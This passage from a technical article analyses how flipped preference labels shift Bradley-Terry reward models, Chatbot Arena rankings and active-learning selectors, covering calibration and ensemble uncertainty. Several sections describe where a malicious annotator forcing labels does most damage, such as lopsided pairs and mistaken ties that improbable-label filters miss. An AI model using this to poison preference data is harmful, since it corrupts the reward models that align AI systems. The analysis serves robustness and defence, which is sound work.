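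3. Use the influence function to estimate how removing each vote would change the gap between these two models. The vote can involve any models on the leaderboard.
4. Remove the votes that would do most to close the gap, up to a chosen limit, and refit the scores exactly.

The final refit ensures that every reversal the method reports is real. The method can still miss reversals, because several votes can have a large effect together even when none of them looks influential alone. The refit confirmed a change at the top of the ranking on all nine datasets in the study, which included tennis and basketball results. The influence formula printed for Bradley–Terry models is worth checking before reimplementing the method, because it contains an extra factor of p(1 − p) that the paper's general expression lacks. That factor would make upsets on lopsided pairs appear much less influential than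 they are.

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed the leader. In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a much weaker model, Vicuna-13b in one and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, in 45th place, in the other. Vicuna-13b is ranked 43rd in the main text but 22nd in an appendix. The paper is also inconsistent about which of two GPT-4 previews originally led, but removing a model's losses raises its score, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have started second and overtaken GPT-4-1106-preview.

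One visitor had asked how to make Python classes that other people could install, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to compare each pair of answers on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 5 (one clearly better). It gave the pairs 4.5 and 5, and rated GPT-4-0125-preview's answer higher both times. A single AI judge from the same developer as GPT-4-0125-preview is weak evidence about what people would prefer, but its ratings agree with the large difference in rank.

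Although the comparisons were lopsided, the contest for first place was extremely close. The leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials when the team removed a random 1% of the votes, and in 97 of 100 when it removed 0.1%. Removing a random 1% should typically move the gap by about a tenth of its standard error, so these rates imply that the top two models were only about 0.07 standard errors apart. Broderick told MIT News that if first place depends on two or three votes out of tens of thousands, nobody can assume the leader will consistently outperform its rivals in use.

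The ranking was harder to change when the leader's margin was wider. After the team excluded every vote involving the second-placed model, overturning the leader took 38 removals. Excluding the models in second to fifth place raised the number to 63. The lopsided votes were still in the data, but they had less influence on the top rank because the contest was no longer so close.

The study removed votes rather than flipping them, which affected the votes it found. For the same H⁻¹x, removing an upset on a lopsided pair moves θ about twice as far as removing a vote on a near tie, so searching for votes to remove favours upsets. Someone who could flip votes would have many more to choose from, including the leader's routine wins over weak models.

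Near-tie comparisons can be influential too, even under removal. The top ten changed when the team removed one win by the tenth-placed model, Gemini Pro, over the eleventh, Mixtral-8x7B. In an earlier version of the analysis, which left out tied votes, it took nine removals to change the leader. All nine were direct contests between the two GPT-4 previews, and the leader had won about 55% of all such contests. The small leaderboard above suggests why both kinds of vote can be influential. Removing one of A's wins over B moves the gap by 0.0167, and removing one of A's losses to C moves it by 0.0165. The direct contest's effect is halved because it is a near tie, but doubled because it involves both models.

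### Matching the measure to the use

For a leaderboard, the relevant measure is whether flipping a vote reverses the order of two neighbouring models, so an auditor should calculate each vote's effect on the gap between their scores. If readers also use the scores to judge how much better one model is than another, the size of that effect matters even when the order stays the same.

Best-of-N selection uses the reward model to score N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. A flipped label matters here only if it changes which response comes first. The second-ranked response is often also good, so the top two scores may be close even if the flipped label came from a lopsided pair that shares some features with those responses. To measure the damage, a team can count how often the selected response changes across a set of typical prompts and weight each change by the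 loss in quality, as rated by a separate judge.

Policy training, which uses the reward to adjust the language model itself, falls somewhere between these ranking decisions and the shift in margin. A common objective maximises the reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The optimal model under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). If the starting model gave two responses the same probability, the optimal model chooses the first over the second with probability σ(z/β).

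The table applies this formula to the two pairs from the exact example with v = 4. Each entry is the change in σ(z/β) from flipping the label.

| Penalty weight β | Tie | Lopsided pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | Almost 1 | Less than 0.000001 |

With a strong penalty, flipping the lopsided pair's label affects the trained model more because it shifts the margin more. With a weak penalty, the trained model nearly always chooses the response with the higher reward, so a flip matters only if it reverses the ranking. Real training usually stops before reaching the optimum, and these values of β are meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. A team can still compute σ(z/β) with its own settings before and after a flip, using pairs of responses that its language model is likely to generate.

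## Reading what the selector's score rewards

With a linear reward, an information-gain selector's score for a pair depends only on the pair's outcome variance p(1 − p) and its margin variance s. The outcome variance measures how close the pair is to a tie, and the margin variance largely determines how far a flipped label moves the estimate. Looking at the two variances separately shows whether a high score means that a flipped label would move the estimate far or only that the pair is near a tie.

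### The gain from one new pair

D-optimal design, the classical form of information-gain selection, maximises the determinant of the information matrix. Let H be this matrix for the labels collected so far. For a candidate pair with feature difference x and predicted preference p, s = xᵀH⁻¹x here means the variance of its margin before it is labelled.

Labelling the pair adds p(1 − p)xxᵀ to H. The matrix determinant lemma gives the effect on the determinant:

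det(H + p(1 − p)xxᵀ) = det(H) × (1 + p(1 − p)s).

If we measure the parameters in units that turn H into the identity matrix, the squared length of x is s. The new label raises the information along x from 1 to 1 + p(1 − p)s and leaves it unchanged in directions perpendicular to x. The determinant is the product of the information along mutually perpendicular directions, so it grows by the same factor.

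If the uncertainty about θ is roughly Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹, its entropy is −½ log det H plus a constant. The label therefore reduces the entropy by

gain = ½ log(1 + p(1 − p)s).

With natural logarithms the gain is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A pair with p(1 − p)s = 1 has a gain of 0.35 nats, or half a bit.

Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019) obtain the same product in *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model*, where they study models with a separate strength for each item. They calculate how fast the log-determinant changes when a small share of the comparisons moves to a new pair. The rate is p(1 − p)s minus the number of free strengths, where s comes from an information matrix scaled to a total weight of one.

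Implementations differ in what H includes. Shen and colleagues test two D-optimal rules. The plain rule computes the determinant from the candidate batch alone, so it can choose pairs that earlier labels have already measured well. Their "past-aware" rule adds the information from earlier labels, and only this version matches the formula above.

### Outcome variance times squared flip shift

Ignoring the new label's own curvature, a flip moves θ by H⁻¹x. Its squared length, measured in standard errors, is

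(H⁻¹x)ᵀ H (H⁻¹x) = xᵀH⁻¹x = s.

The selector ranks pairs by outcome variance times squared flip shift. This supports part of the claim about flipped labels, because a large flip shift raises a pair's score. But closeness to a tie raises the score by increasing the outcome variance, which has no first-order effect on the flip shift.

Outcome variance, p(1 − p), is highest at 1/4 for a tie and falls as a pair becomes more lopsided, so a lopsided pair needs a larger margin variance, s, to reach the same score. For a score of p(1 − p)s = 1, a tie needs a margin variance of 4, a pair with p = 0.9 needs 11, and a pair with p = 0.99 needs 101. The corresponding flip shifts are 2, 3.3 and 10 standard errors. Among pairs with equal scores, the one nearest a tie therefore has the smallest flip shift.

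The same trade-off holds across a whole dataset. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, which Kahle and colleagues apply to Bradley–Terry models, a design is D-optimal exactly when no pair's p(1 − p)s exceeds the number of free strengths. Every pair the design uses reaches this limit. Because p(1 − p) is smaller for more lopsided pairs, the most lopsided pairs in use have the largest margin variance.

Suppose a strong chatbot beats a middling one 75% of the time, and the middling one beats a weak one 90% of the time. These rates satisfy Kahle and colleagues' inequality for when the best design compares only neighbours in the ranking. The design splits the votes equally between the two neighbouring pairs, so with 200 votes each pair gets 100. Each pair's margin is the log of the ratio of wins to losses.

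| Contest | Wins before and after one flip | Change in margin | Change in predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong against middling | 75, then 74 | −0.053 | −0.01 |
| Middling against weak | 90, then 89 | −0.107 | −0.01 |

Each vote has a leverage of 0.01 in both contests, and flipping one changes that contest's predicted preference by one percentage point. But the flip moves the margin twice as far in the more lopsided contest.

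### The same product in BALD

BALD's score, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, also reduces to the product of outcome variance and margin variance when s is small:

1. The plausible margins for the pair have variance s. The slope of σ is p(1 − p), so the plausible values of p have a variance of about (p(1 − p))²s.
2. The entropy curve −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) has a second derivative of −1/(p(1 − p)).
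3. For a smooth curve, the value at the average minus the average of the values is about −½ times the second derivative times the variance.

Multiplying these out gives

½ × 1/(p(1 − p)) × (p(1 − p))²s = ½p(1 − p)s.

The D-optimal gain has the same limit, since log(1 + u) is close to u when u is small. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) derives both formulas for any number of pairs. In the general version, the log of a determinant approximates the information gain, and half the trace of a matrix is an upper bound on that approximation. Kirsch and Gal don't analyse the size of the errors, but they warn that the underlying Gaussian approximation can be poor with little data.

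The formulas give noticeably different values when s is large. At a tie with s = 4, the linear formula gives 0.50 nats and the logarithmic one gives 0.35, while numerically averaging over the Gaussian margins gives a BALD score of 0.23. A yes/no answer can provide at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the logarithmic formula exceeds this at a tie once s is above 12. Early in data collection, when margin variances are large, the logarithmic formula is better for ranking pairs than for estimating how much information each label will provide.

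The score still depends on just two numbers outside the small-s limit. Houlsby and colleagues derived a closed-form approximation to the BALD score from the mean and variance of a Gaussian prediction. *Feedback Coding for Active Learning* (2021) adapts it to logistic regression, where the mean is the pair's margin and the variance is that margin's variance.

### Four candidate pairs

The table compares four pairs under an entropy selector and an information-gain selector. The last column is the exact gap between the margins fitted after each label, calculated as in the one-unknown example, with v set to s. Pair A is the tie from that example, and pair C is the lopsided pair.

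| Pair | p | s | Entropy (bits) | Information gain (nats) | Gap in margin from a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.347 | 2.09 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.99 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.019 | 3.24 |
| D | 0.80 | 9 | 0.72 | 0.446 | 3.26 |

The information-gain selector ranks the pairs D, A, C, B. Their numerically computed BALD scores are 0.31, 0.23, 0.06 and 0.005 nats in that order, so the ranking doesn't depend on the approximation.

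The information-gain selector's first choice, D, also has the largest gap. Such a selector can therefore choose the pair most sensitive to a flipped label, as the claim suggests, without choosing the nearest tie. D ranks first because its margin variance is more than twice A's, which outweighs its lower outcome variance.

The entropy selector gives A and B the same score, although a flipped label moves A's margin about 50 times as far as B's. A team that uses this selector needs to calculate s separately to find the pairs in a query batch where a wrong label would matter.

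Shen and colleagues also test a rule that ignores p and maximises the determinant of the sum of xxᵀ, and so treats every label as having the same outcome variance. If earlier labels did have similar outcome variances, this rule would rank D first and tie A with C, the same order as the first-order ranking by flip shift. Their "maximum difference" rule chooses the pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward, so it would choose C first.

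### Similar responses and different responses with equal rewards

A and B have the same p but very different values of s. Suppose a reward model has two features, thoroughness and brevity, each with a reward parameter of 1, and the labels so far provide information of 4.5 about each parameter.

In pair A, the first response is 3 units more thorough and 3 units less brief than the second. The differences cancel, so the margin is 0, and the margin variance is 9/4.5 + 9/4.5 = 4. If the annotator prefers the first response, the fitted parameters become about 1.17 for thoroughness and 0.83 for brevity. The opposite label swaps these values, so this one label determines which quality has the larger parameter.

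In pair B, the two responses differ by only 0.3 units on each feature. The margin is again 0, but its variance is 0.04. A label favoring the first response changes the parameters to about 1.03 and 0.97, and either label barely changes the margin between the two responses.

A pair of very different responses can also have a low margin variance if earlier labels have already settled the comparison. If the information about each parameter were 450 instead of 4.5, pair A would have a margin variance of 0.04, and either label would move each parameter by only about 0.003. The model would still predict a tie, but now because it had good evidence that people value the two responses equally.

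Two identical responses are the extreme case. Their feature difference is zero, so p is 0.5 and s is zero. An entropy selector gives this pair its maximum score, although neither a correct label nor a flipped one can change the model.

Robotics researchers found a similar problem in a selection rule called volume removal. In their studies, a robot shows a person several movements, or trajectories, and learns a reward from the person's choices. Volume removal selects the question whose answer should remove the most weight from the plausible rewards. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proves that a question with identical trajectories is a global optimum for this rule. With two identical options, every plausible reward assigns probability 1/2 to the answer. Multiplying by that probability halves the total weight but leaves the relative weights unchanged, so the robot learns nothing. The paper adds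 that an optimiser may settle on a different question, which helps explain why volume removal had worked well in practice.

Volume removal can produce questions that people struggle to answer even when the options differ. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), it produced almost indistinguishable trajectories, while selection by mutual information produced questions that were easy to answer. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) explains that similar trajectories leave both the robot and the person unsure of the answer. A useful question is one whose answer the robot cannot predict but the person can give confidently.

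The margin variance reflects this difference. For pair B, 95% of the plausible margins give a p between about 0.40 and 0.60, so annotators would probably split whatever the true parameters are. For pair A, the same range is 0.02 to 0.98. Many of the plausible parameter values imply a clear preference, and the model predicts a tie because its parameters are too uncertain to determine which response people prefer.

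A flipped label on B is therefore barely an error, since another honest annotator could easily have given the same answer. A flipped label on A may contradict what nearly every annotator would say, and the model has little other evidence to correct it. Selecting questions that people find easy should reduce honest mistakes, but each remaining mistake is likely to move the estimate further.

### Why the selector passes over a sensitive lopsided pair

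Flipping a label on C moves the margin almost as far as flipping one on D, but C's information gain is 23 times smaller because Fisher information averages over the possible labels, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities.

The outcome variance is the average of the squared gradient weight, (y − p)², over the model's predicted outcomes:

p(1 − p) = p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p².

For C, the expected label has a probability of 0.99 and a squared weight of 0.0001, while the unexpected label has a probability of 0.01 and a squared weight of 0.98. The unexpected label accounts for 99% of C's outcome variance, but the variance is only 0.0099 because that label is unlikely. If an annotator always gave the unexpected label, the average squared weight would be 0.98, about 99 times as large.

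Like the average shift from a new label, this average suits honest labels but not a malicious annotator. If the model is calibrated, forcing a label to 0 moves the margin on average by p times the gap in the table. That product is 3.21 for C, 2.61 for D, 1.04 for A and 0.02 for B, so C, which the selector ranks third, is the most damaging pair to force to 0. If an already recorded label is swapped at random instead, C and D are almost equally damaging.

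Because Fisher information does not depend on the label, a pair has the same D-optimal score whether its label is correct or flipped. Kirsch and Gal conclude that, under this approximation, selecting pairs without their labels works as well as selecting them with their labels. For the same reason, recomputing the score at the old parameters after a suspicious label arrives will not reveal whether the label was flipped.

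In the exact fit, the margin variance depends on the label. The expected label on C reduces it from 4 to only about 3.9. The unexpected label moves the margin to where the curvature is higher, and the variance falls to about 2.4. If the unexpected label is wrong, the model has moved far from a good estimate and also become more confident.

Skipping C protects the dataset in one respect, because an attacker who can corrupt only queried pairs cannot label C. The protection disappears if the attacker can choose which comparisons to submit, or if the team adds randomly chosen pairs to the dataset.

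### The most informative pair with one feature

An information-gain selector doesn't necessarily favour near ties even when it can choose from every possible pair. Suppose the reward has a single feature, with a known rough value of θ and a current information of H. A pair's margin is z = θx, so its margin variance is

s = x²/H = z²/(θ²H).

The selector's score therefore rises and falls with z²p(1 − p). At a tie this is zero, because two responses with equal rewards must also have equal features. As the responses move apart, z² grows and p(1 − p) shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak for a positive margin:

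z(2p − 1) = 2.

The solution is z ≈ 2.4, or p ≈ 0.92, with an equally good solution at z ≈ −2.4.

| p | Size of margin | z²p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.92 | 2.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.21 |

One label on a pair with p = 0.92 provides about as much information about θ as 11 labels on pairs with p = 0.6. Even a label on a pair with p = 0.99 provides about five times as much as one on a pair with p = 0.6. Comparing two nearly equal responses provides little information about θ because the feature hardly differs between them.

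To first order, a flip moves θ by x/H, so the flip shift keeps growing as the responses move apart. Doubling the margin from 2.4 to 4.8 doubles the flip shift but cuts the information by more than half.

This result depends on having only one feature, where responses can't differ much without having different rewards. With several features, large differences can cancel, as they do in pair A, so a near tie can have a high margin variance. If every pair in the pool had the same margin variance, the information-gain selector would choose the nearest ties, just as an entropy selector does. In a one-feature pool with no margin above 2.4, it would choose the most lopsided pair. Shen and colleagues describe the ideal dataset as one that explores the feature space through pairs with moderate reward differences, which lie between these two cases.

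A team can check its own pool by plotting s against p for the candidates. If s rises as pairs become more lopsided, an information-gain selector will choose fewer near ties than people usually expect.

### Giving uncertain comparisons less weight

Di and colleagues reach a related conclusion about margin variance, starting from a different problem, the contextual dueling bandit. In this problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses two options for a given context and learns only which one won. An adversary sees the chosen pair and the honest label, and can flip up to C labels over T rounds. The algorithm must limit its regret, the total amount by which the rewards of its chosen options fall short of the best available.

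Their algorithm fits a linear reward by maximum likelihood, but gives comparison i the weight

wᵢ = min(1, α/√(xᵢᵀΣᵢ⁻¹xᵢ)).

Here α is a threshold. The matrix Σᵢ has the same form as the information matrix H, except that each earlier comparison has its own weight and a constant κ replaces its outcome variance. This constant is a lower bound, over all possible pairs, on the slope of the function that converts margins to probabilities. The square root in the denominator is therefore a conservative version of √s, and p doesn't appear in it.

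The weight limits the damage from each flip. Reversing a label changes its weighted gradient by wᵢxᵢ, whose size in the metric of Σᵢ is wᵢ√(xᵢᵀΣᵢ⁻¹xᵢ). This size never exceeds α, so C flipped labels add at most αC to the bound on the estimation error.

The weights the rule gives the four candidates have little to do with how close each is to a tie. With H in place of Σ and α set to 0.5, the weights are 0.25 for A, 1 for B, 0.25 for C and 0.17 for D. B is an exact tie but keeps its full weight. A and C get the same reduced weight, although one is a tie and the other is almost certain.

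Di and colleagues motivate the weight with the variance of the predicted preference, which depends on the slope at the pair's margin and is therefore larger near a tie. They then replace the slope with its upper bound, so the final weight doesn't depend on p. Their proof uses this weight directly and doesn't rely on the earlier approximation.

The algorithm also favors uncertain pairs. When it chooses two options, it adds a bonus proportional to √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) to their combined estimated reward. A larger value of √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) makes a pair more attractive to query but, above the threshold, also reduces the weight given to its label. A team using an information-gain selector could likewise give less weight to labels on its most uncertain pairs, but it would then learn less from the uncorrupted labels among them.

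With d features and C known in advance, the regret is at most of the order of

d√T/κ + dC/κ,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of learning from honest labels and the second is the cost of the flips. Di and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on this order for every conversion function they allow. That lower bound uses a function with a constant slope over its working range, however, and so doesn't establish the same limit for the sigmoid in Bradley–Terry models.

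If the number of flips, C, is unknown, the team has to set a tolerance for it. The guarantee holds as long as C stays within that tolerance. If C exceeds it, the only remaining bound grows in proportion to T, so the algorithm may never learn to choose well.

For the sigmoid, a refined version of the algorithm estimates the slope separately for each pair. This removes κ from the part of the bound that grows with T, but not from the part that grows with C. Di and colleagues explain that an adversary who sees each chosen pair can save label flips for the most lopsided pairs, where the slope is close to κ. If margins can reach 4.6 in either direction, 1/κ is about 101, compared with 4 if every pair were a tie. The bound is only an upper limit, so the actual damage may be much smaller, but the guarantee against flipped labels is weakest when the adversary can reach lopsided pairs.

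## Allowing for a miscalibrated model

The probability p* that an honest annotator chooses the first response is unknown, so a selector uses the model's prediction, p. Shen and colleagues' D-optimal score, for example, uses predictions from the previous round's reward model. If p differs from p*, a selector can miss real ties and query pairs on which annotators would nearly all agree. The effect on a flipped label's influence depends on whether the error is in the model's confidence scale, its individual predictions or its margin variance.

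### A wrong confidence scale

Let z be the honest margin, so that p* = σ(z), and suppose the model predicts

p = σ(cz)

for every pair. The model is overconfident if c is above 1 and underconfident if c is below 1. Multiplying every margin by c leaves the same margins closest to zero, so an entropy selector that takes the top 500 pairs takes the same 500 for any c. A rule with a fixed cut-off does change. If a team queries every pair with p between 0.4 and 0.6, doubling c halves the range of honest margins that qualify.

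An information-gain selector ranks pairs by p(1 − p)s, the outcome variance times the margin variance, and c changes the outcome variance. For a pair with z = 2, the outcome variance is 0.42 of its value at a tie when c = 1, 0.07 when c = 2 and 0.79 when c = 0.5. To score as high as a tie, this pair must have 2.4 times the tie's margin variance when the scale is correct (c = 1), but 14 times when the model is overconfident (c = 2).

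The table recalculates p(1 − p)s for the four candidate pairs from the previous section, with their margin variances held fixed.

| Pair | Honest p* | s | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.99 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| D | 0.80 | 9 | 2.00 | 1.44 | 0.50 |

With c = 2, A, the tie, replaces D as the first choice, and B outranks C even though B's two responses are nearly the same. As c falls towards zero, every outcome variance approaches 1/4 and the ranking depends on s alone. Overconfidence therefore narrows selection to ties, while underconfidence favours the pairs whose margins would change most if someone flipped the label.

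In a pool with one feature, the most informative pair has a predicted p of about 0.92. Its true probability is about 0.77 if c = 2 and 0.99 if c = 0.5.

Changing annotators can cause a scale error. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds a commitment parameter to the Bradley–Terry model, equal to 1 for a fully committed annotator and 0 for one who labels at random. If this parameter multiplies the margin, a reward model that fits committed annotators perfectly has c = 2 for a crowd with a commitment of 0.5. In the paper's other model, the annotator answers properly with some probability and otherwise labels at random. If that probability is 80% and random labels are coin tosses, no response can win more than 90% of the time, however large its margin, and no single value of c reproduces that ceiling.

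### Measurements of reward-model calibration

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. *RewardUQ* (2026) measures ECE for four kinds of reward model that estimate their own uncertainty: an ensemble of small networks on a shared language model, an ensemble of low-rank adapters (LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning), a model with random dropout, and a Bayesian linear layer. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, ECE was mostly below 0.10.

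An error of that size can still matter to an information-gain selector. With c = 2, p and p* never differ by more than about 0.15, but at z = 2 the model predicts 0.98 instead of 0.88, which makes its outcome variance too small by a factor of six. These models also had favourable conditions. The team discarded hyperparameter settings with a validation ECE above 0.05 and trained on fixed datasets of roughly 62,000 to 273,000 preferences, far more than a model has in its first active rounds.

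Model size also affected the predictions. The smaller models' predictions clustered around 0.5, although their confident ones were slightly too confident. *RewardUQ* attributes the diminishing gains from larger models to greater overconfidence. If that also holds on a team's own pool, moving to a larger reward model would shift an information-gain selector's choices towards ties.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where each model chooses among four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and precise instruction-following. Calibration therefore needs to be checked even for a model that ranks high on the leaderboard.

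Training can greatly affect calibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 26.7% for a 32-billion-parameter baseline, compared with 10.6% and 5.2% for two models trained to predict a distribution over quality ratings. The paper groups ratings into bad, normal and good before calculating ECE, so these figures are not comparable with *RewardUQ*'s pairwise ones.

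A team can also correct the probabilities after training. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses histogram binning, which replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin, because open preference models may be overconfident. The correction brought predicted and observed frequencies closer on both datasets shown. But it gives every pair in a bin the same p, so an entropy selector can no longer rank those pairs. Dividing all margins by an estimate of c instead preserves their order.

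### Mistaken ties

A model can have a low ECE even when its individual predictions are wrong. Thies and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain on two equally common kinds of day. If it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other, the forecasts are right on average, but each is off by 10 percentage points. Likewise, a group of predicted ties can contain equal numbers of pairs with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. An untrained linear model with θ = 0 predicts a tie for every pair, yet its ECE is zero if the order of the responses is random.

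A model may predict 0.5 for two comparisons with the same H⁻¹x, where one is a true tie and the other is a mistaken tie in which 90% of honest annotators would choose the first response. If someone forces the label to 0, the average displacement relative to an honest label is p* times the flip shift, where p* is the probability that an honest annotator would choose the first response. The displacement is therefore 0.5 times the flip shift for the true tie and 0.9 times for the mistaken one.

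On the mistaken tie, the forced label also replaces one that would probably have corrected the model. In the one-unknown example with a prior variance of 4 and a prior margin of 0, a label moves the estimate to 1.04 or −1.04. The correct margin of the mistaken tie is 2.20, so an honest label usually reduces the error from 2.20 to 1.15, but the forced label raises it to 3.24. On the true tie, the correct margin is 0, so a single label leaves an error of 1.04 whether it is forced or honest. Repeated forced labels still do harm there, because they all move the estimate in the same direction, while honest labels tend to cancel out.

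Wrong labels on mistaken ties are also hard to spot. A filter for improbable labels would flag a 0 on a pair with p = 0.99, but on a predicted tie the model gives both labels a probability of 1/2, so the filter would flag neither. After fitting the wrong label in the example, the model gives that label a probability of 0.74, which makes it look correct.

Forcing the mistaken tie to 1, however, causes an average displacement of only 0.1. Mistaken ties are therefore most useful to an attacker who can read the responses, work out which one people prefer and force the label to favor the other.

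Even a model with correct uncertainty estimates mistakes some pairs for ties. If the margin variance is right, the honest margins of predicted ties spread around zero with variance s, and the table assumes this spread is Gaussian. Its third column gives the average displacement, in flip shifts, from forcing a label against the response most annotators prefer.

| Margin variance s | Pairs with p* above 0.9 or below 0.1 | Displacement from the forced label | Agreement between two honest annotators |
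|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Almost none | 0.54 | 50% |
| 1 | 3% | 0.68 | 59% |
| 4 | 27% | 0.78 | 70% |

Margin variance is usually high early in training, so mistaken ties are common then. An information-gain selector favours comparisons with high margin variance, so the near ties it chooses are more likely to be mistaken than those an entropy selector chooses from the same pool.

### Errors in the margin variance

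Many teams estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among an ensemble of reward models, but this method can't detect an error that all the members share. Suppose every member gives the longer response a 0.95 probability of being preferred, while annotators for this task prefer the shorter one. The predicted outcome variance and the disagreement are both low, so a selector that uses either one won't query the pair, and the error remains.

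Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, call this shared error invisible, and point out that BALD misses it too. They studied next-token prediction instead of reward models. In their experiments with small character-level models, members that shared more of their training disagreed less. The fitted share of disagreement lost was

0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445,

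relative to fully independent runs. Members that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement. When the team trained only LoRA adapters from a late checkpoint, disagreement fell by a further factor of two to four compared with continuing to train all the parameters.

Reward-model ensembles often share even more. *RewardUQ* puts 20 small networks on one language model, and *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trains ten reward heads on a shared foundation. The percentages from next-token prediction may not apply to these ensembles, but they have the same weakness because their members share a language model.

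If an ensemble understates every pair's margin variance by the same factor, the ranking by p(1 − p)s stays the same, but uneven errors can change it. In the four-pair example, A overtakes D if the ensemble estimates D's margin variance at less than 6.25 instead of 9. Even a uniform error misleads an auditor who uses s to predict how far a flip moves a margin, because an ensemble that misses 63% of the variance predicts only 37% of the movement.

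An ensemble can also show no uncertainty at all. Linear members trained to convergence on the same labels, with the same quadratic penalty centred on zero, all reach the same θ, even when there are few labels. *RewardUQ* keeps its small networks different by penalising each one for moving away from its own random starting point. Rewarding disagreement directly is less useful: when Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried it, disagreement increased, but mostly because the individual models became worse.

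Other methods overstate the margin variance. Adding a different constant to each member's rewards doesn't change any predictions, but it makes the members appear to disagree about every response. *RewardUQ* therefore penalises rewards that drift from zero. Calculating the variance of reward differences directly also removes the problem.

*RewardUQ* computes its bounds on a preference by pairing the highest plausible reward for one response with the lowest for the other. This can greatly exaggerate the uncertainty for similar responses, because their rewards tend to rise and fall together. If the responses in pair B from the thoroughness-and-brevity example have feature values of (3, 3) and (2.7, 3.3), each reward has a standard error of about 2. The two standard errors add up to about 4, but the standard error of the margin is only 0.2. A selector that favours wide bounds would rank this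 pair highly even though its label would add almost no information to the model.

The test of those bounds would not reveal the exaggeration. *RewardUQ* reports bound errors typically below 0.04, but its measure penalises a bound only when the observed frequency falls outside it, so very wide bounds get a perfect score.

Using outcome uncertainty and disagreement together gives some protection. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), which trains models to judge individual reasoning steps, found the two signals complementary. When all the members wrongly predict 0.5 for a pair, there is no disagreement, but the pair's high entropy can still get it queried. But if they all wrongly predict 0.95, both signals are low.

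### Exact ties and the scale of the rewards

Suppose the model has the correct ratios between the reward parameters and needs to learn only their overall scale, c. One label's Fisher information about c is z²p(1 − p), the same expression that ranked pairs in the one-feature pool. It is zero at an exact tie, where z = 0, because σ(cz) is then 1/2 for every c and neither answer gives evidence about the scale.

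Labels on pairs very close to a tie provide little more. A thousand labels at p = 0.51 estimate a scale of 1 with a standard error of about 1.6, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. With a thousand labels at p = 0.6, the standard error falls to 0.16. A hundred labels at p = 0.92 give a slightly smaller standard error of 0.15.

An entropy selector can therefore collect a large dataset that leaves the confidence scale almost undetermined. Regularisation then largely determines the scale, usually by pulling the rewards towards zero and making the model underconfident. The selector can still rank pairs by closeness to a tie, but anything else that uses the probabilities becomes less reliable, including information-gain scores and estimates of how often one response will beat another.

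Each lopsided label in such a dataset has a lot of influence because the entropy selector collected so few of them. Suppose the dataset contains 1,000 exact ties and 20 labels on pairs with the same honest margin, and annotators chose the favoured response in 18 of those 20. Without regularisation, the fitted margin is log(18/2) = 2.20. Flipping one of the 18 lowers it to log(17/3) = 1.73. If only the overall scale is free to change, every margin in the model shrinks by 21%, and the 1,000 ties do not limit the change.

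### How a wrong p affects H and the computed influence

The information matrix H has two uses, and miscalibration affects them differently. One is predicting how far the fit will move after a label is flipped, since H is the curvature of the training objective. The correct p for this is the one at the fitted θ, even if annotators' choices don't match it.

A team that recalibrates its model's probabilities after training should therefore use the original probabilities for this calculation. Suppose c = 2 and every label in some direction comes from a pair with an honest margin of 2. If the team halves all the predicted margins and puts the corrected probabilities into H, the information in that direction will be about six times too large and the computed flip shift about six times too small.

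Probabilities from an earlier round can cause the opposite error. If H uses predictions from an overconfident round with c = 2, and retraining then restores the correct scale, the computed flip shift is about six times too large. With c = 0.5, it is about half the correct size. Labels on near ties contribute little to either error, because p(1 − p) is almost flat around p = 1/2.

The second use of H is to estimate the uncertainty in θ, through H⁻¹. This requires p(1 − p) to match the actual variance of the labels. When it doesn't, statisticians often use the sandwich estimator

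H⁻¹GH⁻¹, with G = Σ(y − p)²xxᵀ,

which replaces the predicted variances with the squared errors of the recorded labels. This helps when confident predictions are wrong. It can't detect mistaken ties, because (y − 1/2)² is 1/4 for either label.

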